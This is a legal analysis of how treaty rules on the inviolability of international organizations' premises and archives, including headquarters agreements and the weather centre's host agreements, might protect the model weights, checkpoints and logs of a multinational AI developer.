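# Inviolability of International Organizations' Premises, Archives and Electronic Records as Protection for AI Model Weights

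## Model weights, international organizations and headquarters agreements

States that host an international organization usually promise that their police will not enter its buildings without its permission, their courts will not order its files opened, and their officials will not seize its property. Lawyers call this protection inviolability, which is roughly a ban on unilateral interference by state authorities with a protected place, record or thing. An international organization here means a body that states create by treaty and that has its own legal personality, such as the United Nations or CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

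Much of the standard wording on inviolability dates from the 1940s, when organizations kept their records mostly on paper. Researchers now propose that states jointly fund a new international body to build advanced AI. Its most valuable asset would be its model weights, which are files that a thief could copy in an afternoon. No known treaty text or court ruling names model weights. How far inviolability would protect them must therefore be argued by analogy from treaty wording, rulings about other kinds of records, and a few recent agreements on data.

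### Weights, checkpoints, training data and logs

A current AI model takes in words or images as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces an answer. Its behavior depends on the numbers it multiplies by, which are called the model weights. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on training data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Anyone with the finished weights, a short program that describes how they fit together, and enough computing power can run the model.

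Training can take months, so developers save the state of the model at intervals, called a checkpoint, in case something crashes. A checkpoint usually holds the weights plus data that the training program needs to resume, which can take up more room than the weights. Early checkpoints perform poorly, but a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model and may date from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

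A headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gave the size of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A fast office connection of ten gigabits per second would transfer it in about an hour and a quarter. Such a file is much harder to produce than to copy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, though it tells readers to treat the projection with caution.

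Copies of the weights exist in several places at once. The working copy is a set of files on the storage servers of a data hall. Backups sit on other disks or on tape, often in another city or country, so that a fire cannot destroy the only copy. While the model runs, its weights are also in the memory of the AI chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of 5.6 terabytes needs at least 70 of them, each holding part of the weights. Cutting the power erases this copy but not the files on disk. Police who seize one server from such a cluster may get only a fragment of the weights, but they can get the complete set by copying the storage volume, along with the key if the files are encrypted.

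A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original and does not wear out. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the copy and cannot recall it. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the owner's usage limits and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Legal rules about taking things fit weights poorly because they developed around objects that the owner loses when someone else takes them.

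Training data is the material the model learned from. Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the data a leading developer needs is public, but that the expensive part, expert labelling and annotation, is usually privately held. They expect member states to contribute their own data and some companies to license theirs. An international developer would then hold a good deal of data that belongs to others.

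Logs record training runs, staff activity on the system, and users' exchanges with the model. Nobody can run a model from its logs, but the logs can show how the developer built it, who copied which file and when, and what a particular user wanted to know. Many investigators would find this more interesting than the weights.

### Who might want them

The most obvious threats to model weights are espionage and theft. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns about industrial espionage and about technology reaching geopolitical competitors and malicious non-state actors. A foreign intelligence service would want the weights so that it could use the model or look for weaknesses in it. A criminal group might want to sell them or run the model with its safeguards removed.

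Many demands for a developer's data or property would be made in good faith through ordinary legal channels. Police and prosecutors in the host state might suspect an employee of fraud, or a user of planning an attack with the model's help, and ask for the logs. A publisher who believes that the developer trained on its books would ask a court for the training data. A builder with an unpaid invoice might ask a court to seize whatever the developer owns, including servers. A search that takes whole disks can include the weights even when nobody is seeking them.

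Member states pay for the model, and one of them may think its contribution entitles it to a copy, or may want to take one when it leaves. To address this, Petropoulos and colleagues want rules that allow members to punish unauthorized technology transfer, up to expulsion, though expelling a member does not get the file back.

### Proposals for a multinational developer

In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues urge "AI bridge powers" to build models jointly, citing CERN, Airbus and the fusion project ITER as precedents. These are states with real talent and computing capacity, but too little of either to reach the frontier of AI alone. The work would be concentrated in a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership might rent computers at first, but say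 it should minimize its use of machines that are in non-member states or foreign-owned. They warn that the security of data and algorithms on such machines could not be guaranteed, that a provider could tamper with the model's behaviour, and that a dispute between governments could end the partnership's access.

The memo contains almost no legal detail. It names no host state, proposes no legal form and does not discuss immunities. It also leaves open whether the founders would license the models, run them centrally for members or release them to everyone. These are large gaps in a plan whose whole argument is about sovereignty. A core facility has to be on some state's territory, and the concern about a foreign state controlling the machines applies, in a milder form, when the host is a fellow member.

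*Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos and colleagues, is more specific. It sorts the research into two security tiers. Sensitive work would stay with in-house teams, with very limited outside collaboration and a central facility in a carefully chosen place, while the rest could spread across partner institutions and several computing hubs. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. For models too risky to publish, it would license the weights to qualified firms, which would hold copies and build products on them. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and sell only the use of them. Fewer places would therefore hold copies of more dangerous models, but many companies would still have the weights of those in the middle range.

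They also considered an intergovernmental organization like the original CERN, the legal form that matters most for inviolability, but rejected it because they thought it would take too long to set up. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of its founding treaty. They cite EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, which was operating ten months after it was proposed. This faster route would complicate protection outside the EU. A Joint Undertaking is created under EU law, and its protection would come mainly from the EU's own protocol on privileges and immunities, which the member states have accepted. But the plan also includes Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members, and Canada, for example, would have to agree separately to protect a data hall in Toronto.

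### The World AI Cooperation Organization

One AI organization founded by treaty already exists, at least on paper. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam,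 Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July.

WAICO does not appear to develop AI models itself. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, lists three priorities: helping developing countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research; matching supply with demand among members and encouraging shared open-source projects; and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives a similar list that includes wider access to AI technologies and services. Neither report describes WAICO training its own model. Openly released weights need no secrecy, since anyone can download them, but joint research could leave WAICO holding data or models that its members want to keep private.

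The organization is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first state to ratify, put the number of founding members at 38, and described work to make the organization operational as still in progress. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement, and its foreign ministry is to notify Beijing, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026), published on 18 November. None of these reports gives a date for the agreement's entry into force.

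The text of the WAICO agreement does not seem to be public, so it is unclear what the founders have promised about the organization's premises and files. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints China's ratification decision in full, and it is a single sentence with no treaty attached. CCTV News's summary of the agreement lists purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but does not mention privileges. This is weak evidence that the agreement omits them, because the list is open-ended and founding treaties often leave the subject for later.

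### Four layers of law

A founding treaty may contain little detail about privileges and immunities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), entitles the organization to those it needs to carry out its functions on the territory of every member state. Lawyers call this standard, which grants only the protections an organization needs for its work, functional necessity. The details have to come from a separate agreement with each state. The OPCW's *关于禁止化学武器组织特权和豁免的协定* is a draft of such an agreement, with a blank for the name of the state.

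Other organizations deal with all their members at once, through a convention on privileges. Many of these conventions are modelled on the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, usually called the General Convention. The General Convention protects only the UN, so a new body outside the UN needs its own agreement, however closely it resembles a UN office. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had its own agreement since 1959, which a United Nations list of such treaties puts under a separate heading. The International Criminal Court also has one, with articles on waiver (giving up a protection in a particular case) and on cooperation with national authorities.

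These texts take time, and states join them one by one. The UN's specialized agencies share a 1947 convention, but each state decides agency by agency whether to apply it. The annex for the World Intellectual Property Organization dates from October 1977, yet according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Annex XV*, Armenia undertook to apply it only in 2022 and Albania in September 2025. At the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), members had at one stage settled every point of their draft agreement on privileges except which language versions would be authentic, and the text went back to committee over that. If an AI developer started training before its members had ratified such a convention, its backups abroad could be subject to ordinary national law, with perhaps one general sentence in the founding treaty to rely on.

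The host state usually signs a third text, a bilateral treaty with the organization called a headquarters agreement, or a seat or host agreement. It is the natural place to settle practical matters, such as which buildings count as the organization's premises, who may enter them, and what happens in a fire. A headquarters agreement with one country does not protect a data hall in another.

Finally, protection can depend on national law. In some countries, including Britain, a treaty gives nobody rights in court until parliament passes legislation to implement it. A magistrate there who is asked for a search warrant will look for a statute or order that names the organization. In the United States, the president designates by executive order the organizations that benefit from the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. A state that signs a treaty without passing the necessary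 legislation breaks its promise to the organization, but its police may still be able to enter the premises lawfully under national law.

### The AI body and its four states

A hypothetical example shows how these layers apply to actual files. A group of states has created an AI developer by treaty, with its own legal personality. This developer, the "AI body", has trained a model about the size of Kimi K3, keeps the weights secret, and deals with four states.

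| State | What is there | What the state has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| H, the host state | The seat and the main data hall: working weights, checkpoints, training data, logs and the chips that run the model | The founding treaty, the convention on privileges and a headquarters agreement |
| P | A backup of the weights on the servers of a commercial provider | No headquarters agreement; the rest is open |
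| M | A copy of the weights, on loan to the government | The founding treaty, as a member, and perhaps the convention on privileges |
| N | Officially nothing | Nothing: N is a rival and not a member |

State H has made the most promises and has the most opportunities to break them, since its police, courts and fire brigade are near the data hall. In State P the AI body has no building, and the machines belong to a company that must obey local law. A prosecutor there can serve an order on the company without contacting the AI body. State M already has the weights on its own computers, with permission, so the AI body's difficulty there is keeping M to the terms of the loan and getting the copy deleted when the loan ends. State N would have to break in, most likely over a network and from its own territory. A treaty binds only the states that are party to it, so the AI body could not hold N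 to any of the texts in the table and would have to rely on whatever protection general international law provides.

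## What inviolability means in law

The General Convention makes the premises and archives of the United Nations inviolable without defining the word. States took the term from the law on embassies and were applying it to international bodies as early as 1885, when a commission for the Congo received inviolability. Dikker Hupkes (2009), in *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations*, suggests that early drafters left the term unexplained because diplomatic practice had already made its meaning clear.

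Inviolability bans unilateral interference. For archives, this includes searches, seizures and orders to hand over documents, according to *Does the Inviolability of Archives Lead to a Catch-22 Situation?* (Kaiser, 2017). Because the ban covers only unilateral interference, police do not breach it by entering the AI body's data hall at the director's invitation, as long as they keep to what the director agreed to.

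A state that grants inviolability has a duty to abstain. Its officials must stay out unless the organization consents, and they may not use legal powers from outside to get the same result. Díaz-González, who studied the subject for the UN's International Law Commission, listed search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and attachment (seizing property to secure a debt) among the prohibited measures. In his view, the word "inviolable" itself implies the ban, so a treaty need not list each measure.

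The state usually also has a duty to protect against interference by others. How much it must do depends on the agreement. Dikker Hupkes found that some Dutch headquarters agreements require due diligence (roughly, reasonable efforts), some require "effective and adequate" measures, some borrow the wording used for embassies, and some do not mention protection. Whether the duty extends to defending an organization's network against hackers is less settled.

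The two duties can conflict. If a crowd gathers outside the AI body's data hall, State H's police should hold it back at the fence. If some people get over the fence, the police need the AI body's consent to follow them, unless the headquarters agreement lets the police presume consent in an emergency.

### Immunity, territory, secrecy and security

Inviolability differs from immunity from jurisdiction, which is freedom from being sued or tried in national courts. If a builder sues the AI body in State H over an unpaid invoice, immunity from jurisdiction gets the case dismissed. If State H instead prosecutes one of the model's users for planning an attack, the court has full power to try the user, and the AI body's immunity from jurisdiction is irrelevant because the body is not on trial. But inviolability stops the court from forcing the body to produce the user's logs.

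Immunity from execution protects an organization's property from measures to enforce a judgment. If the AI body agreed to let the builder's case go ahead and lost, the builder would want bailiffs to take some of its servers. Under the General Convention, the UN's consent to a lawsuit never extends to execution, and a similar clause would protect the AI body's servers. Inviolability overlaps with this protection but is wider, since it also bars police searches unrelated to a debt.

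An embassy is part of the host state's territory, not foreign soil as many people believe. According to *Extraterritoriality* (Hofman and How, 2016), lawyers long ago gave up the legal fiction of extraterritoriality, which makes even less sense for an international organization because it has no home territory for its buildings to belong to. The AI body's data hall is therefore part of State H, and theft is a crime there as it is elsewhere in the state. If an employee steals a colleague's laptop in the hall, the police cannot enter to make an arrest, but they can wait at the gate.

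State H's regulations apply inside the premises too. If H required AI developers to test models for dangerous abilities and admit inspectors, the AI body would have to run the tests but could turn the inspectors away. Some headquarters agreements also let the organization make internal rules that override conflicting local law, as the International Criminal Court can in the Netherlands. Dikker Hupkes argues that an organization has this power only if the agreement expressly grants it, and reports that most such rules have displaced local inspection and enforcement but left the substance of local law in place.

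Trade secrecy law gives the owner of confidential business information a claim against people who wrongfully take, use or reveal it. If an engineer leaves the AI body with the weights and sells them to a company, the AI body could sue the company for misusing a trade secret. Inviolability would give it no claim against the company, because only states have promised to respect it. But inviolability does not depend on secrecy. Kaiser notes that it covers an organization's information whether or not the organization has classified it. If the AI body published an early model, it would lose the trade secret, but State H's police still could not seize the copy on the AI body's servers.

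Inviolability makes an intrusion unlawful but does not make it harder to carry out. That requires technical security, which covers locks, guards, access controls and encryption. If State N's hackers reach the storage servers, a treaty will not keep them from using the weights, but encryption may.

### Absolute protection or case-by-case necessity

Lawyers disagree about whether inviolability still applies when an interference would not harm the organization. For example, State H's prosecutors might copy one user's logs, leave the model running, and argue that the AI body's work was unaffected.

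The argument for a case-by-case test starts from the reason for the protection. Article 105 of the UN Charter grants the UN the privileges that are "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". On this view, the protection has no basis in a case where it serves no purpose, and insisting on it may let a criminal go free or leave a victim without evidence. States may also limit most human rights for good reason. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the European Space Agency's immunity from an employment claim only after asking whether the immunity was proportionate and whether the workers had another way to protect their rights. Slovenia lost a case in which it argued for a functional reading of inviolability, after the European Commission took it to the EU's Court of Justice over a police seizure of central bank records.

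Dikker Hupkes takes the opposite view. He thinks functional necessity determines which buildings count as premises, and that every building that qualifies gets full protection. The best argument for this is that if State H could enter whenever it judged that no harm would follow, the other members could not be sure that H was not reading files that belong to all of them. Kaiser makes a similar point about the World Bank, whose two main institutions had 189 and 173 member states when she wrote. If each member could weigh the bank's protection against its own interests, little of that protection would be left. The problem would be worse for model weights, because a host could copy the AI body's most valuable asset and still truthfully say that it had not interrupted the body's work.

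The treaty texts support absolute protection. The General Convention contains no balancing test for premises or archives, and it shields UN property from "any other form of interference". When states want exceptions, they write them into their agreements, as the Netherlands did with the OPCW and the Permanent Court of Arbitration to allow the reasonable application of fire protection rules. Such clauses would serve little purpose if a general exception already existed.

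The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, came close to the same position in its advisory opinion *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025). It said that schools and clinics run by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, were UN premises if their services formed part of UNRWA's mandate, and that Israel had to respect the inviolability of such premises even during armed conflict. The Court added that a member state must not set aside its obligations solely on its own assessment that the organization has abused its privileges. Vice-President Sebutinde disagreed with much of this. In her view, UN privileges cover only conduct within the proper execution of the organization's functions, and nobody had thoroughly investigated the complaints against UNRWA.

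The opinion leaves some room for doubt. According to the Court, the UN's own decision that a building is its premises creates a presumption that states can set aside only for "the most compelling reasons". In *The UN in the Line of Fire* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Kunyang Li objects that the Court never explained what such reasons would be and said only that military damage to UN buildings "may" breach the General Convention. Li also reports that the vast majority of states that made written submissions supported absolute protection in wartime, and that none opposed it.

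The parties can still agree on limits to absolute protection, and Kaiser leaves open whether international human rights law might impose others. One Dutch agreement, with the International Organization for Migration, preserves the government's right to take all precautionary measures in the interests of its security. Dikker Hupkes does not read this as an exception to inviolability. A state that hosts an advanced AI developer would probably ask for the same clause, and the AI body's lawyers should resist it or define it narrowly, since the state might not accept his reading during a real security scare.

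### Whom it binds

Each of the AI body's treaties binds those of States H, M and P that have joined it, but not private people. A burglar who breaks into the data hall violates H's criminal law rather than the treaty, although H may violate the treaty if it made no effort to stop the burglar.

The AI body would need to rely on customary international law against State N. This is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It can bind states that never signed the relevant treaty.

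Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias make the case against a state like N in the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021). They accept that joining a treaty normally proves little about custom, since a party may only be keeping its promise. But the International Court of Justice has held that a treaty rule can become custom if participation is very widespread and representative and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. The General Convention has 162 parties. Later treaties repeat its provisions, often word for word, which they count as further evidence of practice and belief. They also cite the Dutch Supreme Court, which held that unwritten law entitled the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal to immunity from jurisdiction even without an agreement.

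Their other argument rests on legal personality, not on the number of treaties. Under the prevailing view, they write, a body with its own members, organs, powers and objectives is a legal person in relation to every state, including non-members. They regard privileges and immunities as part of that personality. If so, N would have to respect the AI body's privileges even though it never agreed to them.

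These arguments have gaps when applied to the AI body. The 162 parties to the General Convention promised to protect an organization to which nearly every state belongs, which is weak evidence of what N owes to a group of its rivals. The International Law Commission, which Buchan and Tsagourias cite, concluded that a provision repeated across treaties may reflect custom but does not necessarily do so. The Dutch ruling concerned lawsuits, and the Netherlands was hosting the tribunal. When the International Court of Justice recognized the UN's legal personality towards non-members in 1949, it relied on the fact that the UN's founders made up the vast majority of the international community, which would not be true of an AI developer with a dozen members.

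Scholars are divided too. Dikker Hupkes quotes Iain Scobbie as saying that organizations have a customary right to inviolable premises, and that he found no challenge to this in the literature or case law. Jan Klabbers, a leading critic of functional necessity, is more cautious. According to Dikker Hupkes, he accepts that the large number of treaties may show a customary duty to grant privileges and immunities, but does not say whether any specific privilege or immunity, such as inviolable premises, is customary law.

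A Council of Europe committee expressed doubt more directly in 1969. It saw no obvious need for every organization with purely technical or administrative functions to have inviolable premises, and thought that inviolable archives might sometimes be enough. The Dutch Language Union has this arrangement, with protection for its archives but not its buildings. State N could describe the AI body as a technical organization of this kind, but that would help N less if weights count as archives, because they could be protected even if the premises were not.

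Dikker Hupkes concludes that inviolability of premises is probably customary law, though he admits it is hard to prove that states act from a sense of legal obligation. His evidence comes mainly from states that host organizations. Custom is therefore more useful against State H than against State N. It could help against H if, for example, the AI body moves in before the headquarters agreement enters into force. The AI body could also plead custom against N, but it would be unwise to store the weights on the assumption that the plea would succeed.

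### A raid, a court order, a wiretap and a power cut

A police raid on the data hall is the simplest breach. A warrant from a State H judge does not make the raid lawful, because inviolability excludes the use of official powers under national law. Arab News' *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center* (2026) reports that Israeli forces entered an UNRWA training centre in East Jerusalem in August 2026, stayed there and carried out works while UNRWA staff were present. The UN Secretary-General called the entry unlawful. i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Netanyahu justified the seizure on the grounds that UNRWA employees were involved in terrorism and in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The International Court of Justice had rejected unilateral action on such grounds ten months earlier.

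A court order to produce the AI body's weights would be a breach if the weights count as archives, even if nobody enters the building or seizes anything. Inviolability covers compelled production, as Canada's Supreme Court confirmed when it refused to make the World Bank hand over documents. The court can still ask for material, and the General Convention requires the UN to cooperate with national authorities in the proper administration of justice. Kaiser derives a procedure from this and similar provisions. Under it, the authorities explain why they need particular documents, and the organization either provides them or gives reasons for refusing. The AI body could reasonably release one user's logs this way and withhold the weights.

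A wiretap on the fibre line is harder to classify. State H can attach it to a cable outside the fence, where the rule on premises offers little protection. Buchan and Tsagourias count computer systems as part of the premises only if the hardware is physically inside. They find other grounds for protection in the General Convention, which protects property from interference, protects archives wherever they are, and gives the UN's correspondence the same protection as diplomatic couriers and bags. They compare an email to a courier's dispatch and an attachment to a diplomatic bag, which officials may look at from outside but may not open. If the analogy holds, H may not read the AI body's traffic, but it may be free to record how much data goes where. Those records alone could reveal when the AI body sent 5.6 terabytes to its backup in State P.

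A power cut stops the model and erases a training run's progress since the last checkpoint, even though nobody enters the premises or accesses a file. The Dutch agreement with the International Criminal Court obliges the authorities to ensure that nobody deprives the Court of its premises. Dikker Hupkes reads "deprived" as a practical test, which most likely depends on whether the organization can still use the space for its work. The AI body could not use a data hall without electricity, so State H would breach such a clause if it cut the power to put pressure on the body.

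The answer is less clear if H rations electricity for everyone during a shortage, or if a private utility disconnects the hall over an unpaid bill. A treaty that only declares the premises inviolable would leave much open to dispute, and the chips would sit idle in the meantime. If an organization's main building may use as much electricity as a town, its headquarters agreement should cover the power supply.

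## Premises and police entry

Police with a warrant for the AI body's data hall need to know where the inviolable premises begin, because they cannot execute the warrant inside them without the organization's consent. Premises are the land, buildings or parts of buildings that an organization uses for its official functions. Agreements define them either by naming the place or by describing its use.

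### Premises by map and premises by use

An agreement can define the protected premises by address, land registry number or map. The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the Sixth Committee* (1947), protects a "headquarters district" in New York defined in an annex. Adding other land or buildings to the district requires a supplemental agreement with the American authorities. A police officer can check this kind of boundary on a plan, but an organization that needs more space must get the host government's agreement to extend it.

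Most agreements define premises by use, according to Dikker Hupkes. The International Criminal Court's agreement with the Netherlands covers buildings, parts of buildings and areas "made available to, maintained, occupied or used by the Court" in connection with its functions, along with their installations and facilities. If the Court starts using another building, the agreement protects it without an amendment. A definition like this arguably covers a hotel room while an organization works in it.

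Some agreements that define premises by their use still give the host state a say. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has protected premises only where it and the Dutch government have agreed on the use. The European Space Agency and the European Patent Organisation must give the Netherlands maps of their sites. If an agreement doesn't define premises, Dikker Hupkes would identify them by their use, since the protection exists to serve the organization's work.

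Either method would cover a data hall that the AI body owns on the day the agreement is signed, but both could cause problems when the AI body expands. With a map, a second hall on the next plot would not be covered until State H agreed to add it, and a government in dispute with the AI body could delay. With a definition based on use, the parties could disagree about when use begins. A hall "made available to" the AI body would be covered once the builders handed it over. If the agreement required the AI body to be using the hall, police might argue that they could still enter while technicians were installing the first racks. The AI body would do best to attach a plan of the main site to the agreement and add a clause covering any other building it uses after notifying State H.

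### Leased halls and shared buildings

It does not matter who owns the building. One example is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization that runs weather models on its own supercomputers. Its *Agreement between the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany and the European Centre*, which covers an office in Bonn, defines premises as the places the organization possesses and uses, "notwithstanding their ownership".

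A leased data hall would therefore be as well protected as one the AI body owned, which may worry the landlord. The weather centre's new headquarters are on a 50-year lease from the University of Reading, and the British government must return the building empty when the lease ends. According to the UK Government's *ECMWF Command Paper* (2024), the university feared it might not get the building back if the centre stayed on. The British government agreed to bear the resulting costs, though it considered the risk very low. A landlord in State H would probably want the same guarantee, because a court could order the AI body out but bailiffs could not enter to enforce the order.

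Lawyers disagree about whether an organization must use a building exclusively for official work for the building to be protected. Díaz-González's draft article for the International Law Commission protected only premises used "solely" for official functions, and the 1963 convention on consulates has a similar requirement. Dikker Hupkes notes that the Dutch agreements he quotes omit such words, and concludes that exclusive use is a condition only where a text includes it. He also argues that if an organization officially occupies a building but its use of the building is unclear, the host should assume that the use is official.

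This matters for a data hall because computers are easy to share. If the AI body rented idle chips to a private company at night, State H could argue under a strict clause that the hall was no longer used solely for official functions. Selling access to the AI body's own model is safer, provided the founding treaty lists such sales among the body's functions. The negotiators should leave the word "exclusively" out of the headquarters agreement, and the AI body should not host outside customers' machines in the hall.

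When an organization shares a building with private companies, its premises do not include the companies' rooms and usually do not include common areas such as a lobby or a general staircase. Suppose the AI body rents a cage, which is a locked, fenced-off area, in a commercial data centre in State P and installs its own servers there. Police with the necessary powers under P's law can enter the building, search the next customer's cage and walk up to the door of the AI body's cage.

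Whether the police may open the cage depends first on whether P has promised to protect the AI body's premises. If it has, the Court's wording would probably cover the cage as part of a building that the AI body uses. The Bonn wording also requires possession, which is easy to show if only the AI body has the keys and harder if the operator's technicians also enter. A map of the premises would settle whether the cage is covered, as long as someone updates it when the operator moves the cage.

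Even if the cage were protected, the operator would still hold useful evidence, such as camera recordings and visitor lists. If the AI body instead rented space on the operator's own machines, it would have no premises of its own to protect and would depend on the rules about archives and property.

### Substations and second sites

A substation lowers grid voltage to a level the data hall can use. If it is inside the fence and the AI body runs it, a definition of premises that includes "installations and facilities" should cover it. If the grid company runs it, perhaps for other customers as well, the AI body would struggle to show that the substation is part of its premises, whoever owns the land.

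A map is the better method here, and the UN's agreement with the United States offers a precedent. The agreement allows the UN to operate radio equipment outside the headquarters district where efficiency requires it. If the UN asks, the American authorities must arrange for it to acquire or use a suitable site and for that site to become part of the district. A similar clause could bring the substation inside the mapped boundary, so that State H's officials could not enter it to switch off the power.

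The grid company's engineers would still need access to the premises. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is an intergovernmental research body with a site at Monterotondo in Italy. The *Agreement between the Government of the Italian Republic and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* requires the laboratory to let utility staff, on request, inspect and repair cables and pipes on its premises, under conditions that do not stop its work. It also requires Italy to install equipment for emergency power, which might be more valuable to an AI developer than an inviolable substation.

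A backup data centre in another state needs a guarantee of inviolability from that state too, because existing definitions of premises can be limited to one country. The International Criminal Court's definition covers only places in the Netherlands, and the one in the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' Bonn agreement covers only places in Germany.

### The weather centre's three host states

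The weather centre has obtained such a promise twice, for sites outside Britain. Its founding convention gives it legal personality in every member state and puts its headquarters at Shinfield Park, near Reading, unless its council decides otherwise (text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 2011). It now has separate agreements with Britain, Italy and Germany.

The weather centre also trains AI models. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, trained on records of past weather, went into operational use in February 2025. The centre therefore resembles the AI body, but its example cannot show whether inviolability keeps weights secret, because it has published that system's weights.

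The data centre is in Bologna. The Italian government explained the choice of site in a report to parliament, the Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo* (2017). The weather centre needed more room for its computers and found Britain's 2015 proposals technically and financially inadequate. It then held a competition, which Italy won with a site in a former tobacco factory, ahead of Iceland, Finland, Luxembourg and Britain.

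The agreement that Italy and the weather centre signed on 22 June 2017 defines the Bologna premises by map. Red marks the areas that Italy would provide at the start, and blue marks the neighbouring areas that the centre can request between July 2024 and June 2033. This partly solves the main problem with maps, since Italy agreed to the expansion before anyone needed it. The AI body could ask State H for the same, though it would have to guess how much space it will want in ten years.

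The region of Emilia-Romagna owns the buildings, the weather centre uses them free of charge, and the national government pays the region €250,000 a year towards upkeep. A second annex sets out the privileges and immunities Italy grants the centre and its Bologna staff, in line with the centre's 1973 protocol. That protocol makes the archives inviolable. It also gives the centre immunity from jurisdiction and execution, as ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* explains. The Italian government's report does not describe the terms on which police may enter. They may differ from the terms in Bonn, because Italy gave its police unusually wide access in the EMBL agreement.

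The Bologna agreement also shows that an announcement of ratification can be premature. A week after the signing, the Italian Foreign Ministry's *ECMWF data centre in Bologna* (2017) announced the agreement's "ratification and coming into force", but the government did not send the Senate a bill to authorize ratification until 19 July. The Senate passed the bill on 5 October, and it then had to go to the lower house. If the AI body had moved its weights in because of the announcement, it would have been relying on a treaty that parliament had not yet approved.

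The 2024 Bonn agreement defines premises to include "furnishings and other fixtures and equipment" as well as buildings and grounds, so a data hall's server racks and cooling machines could count as part of the protected place. With the German government's consent, the premises also include any location the weather centre uses temporarily for meetings or as necessary accommodation. If a flood forced the AI body to move its servers to a borrowed building, a similar clause could protect the new building, but only after the government agreed.

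States give these organizations inviolable premises even though their work is technical. The UK Government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) does the same for a body that studies forests. In 1969 a Council of Europe committee doubted whether technical organizations needed this protection, but its view has had little influence on recent drafting, at least in these cases. An AI developer's request for the same protection would not be unusual.

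### Who may let the police in

Entry clauses differ mainly in who may consent to entry and whether the organization is free to refuse. An early example is the *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe* (1964), published in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series. It concerns the Allied Headquarters on Dutch soil that were subordinate to Supreme Headquarters, NATO's military command. The table compares it with five other agreements.

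| Organization and host | Who may consent | Special rule for criminal investigations |
|---|---|---|
| UN, United States (1947) | The Secretary-General | None |
| Europol, Netherlands (1998) | The Director, or someone acting for the Director | None |
| International Criminal Court, Netherlands (2007) | The Registrar, or a staff member the Registrar designates | None |
| Weather centre, Germany (2024) | The head of the Bonn office | None |
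| EMBL, Italy | The Director General | Consent presumed, unless the crime was part of the laboratory's official activity |
| Allied Headquarters, Netherlands (1964) | The Commander or Director | Consent owed at once to anyone with a senior prosecutor's written authorization |

Suppose State H's police suspect one of the AI body's engineers of taking bribes from a supplier and want to search the engineer's office in the data hall. Under any of the first four agreements, they would need the body's consent. Even Europol, which exists to help police forces, can refuse to let the Dutch police into its headquarters. The Criminal Court's clause applies to "competent authorities" who want to perform an official duty, while Europol's applies to anyone legally authorized to enter a place. Dikker Hupkes thinks the two have the same scope. Tax officials, labour inspectors and bailiffs would also need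 consent.

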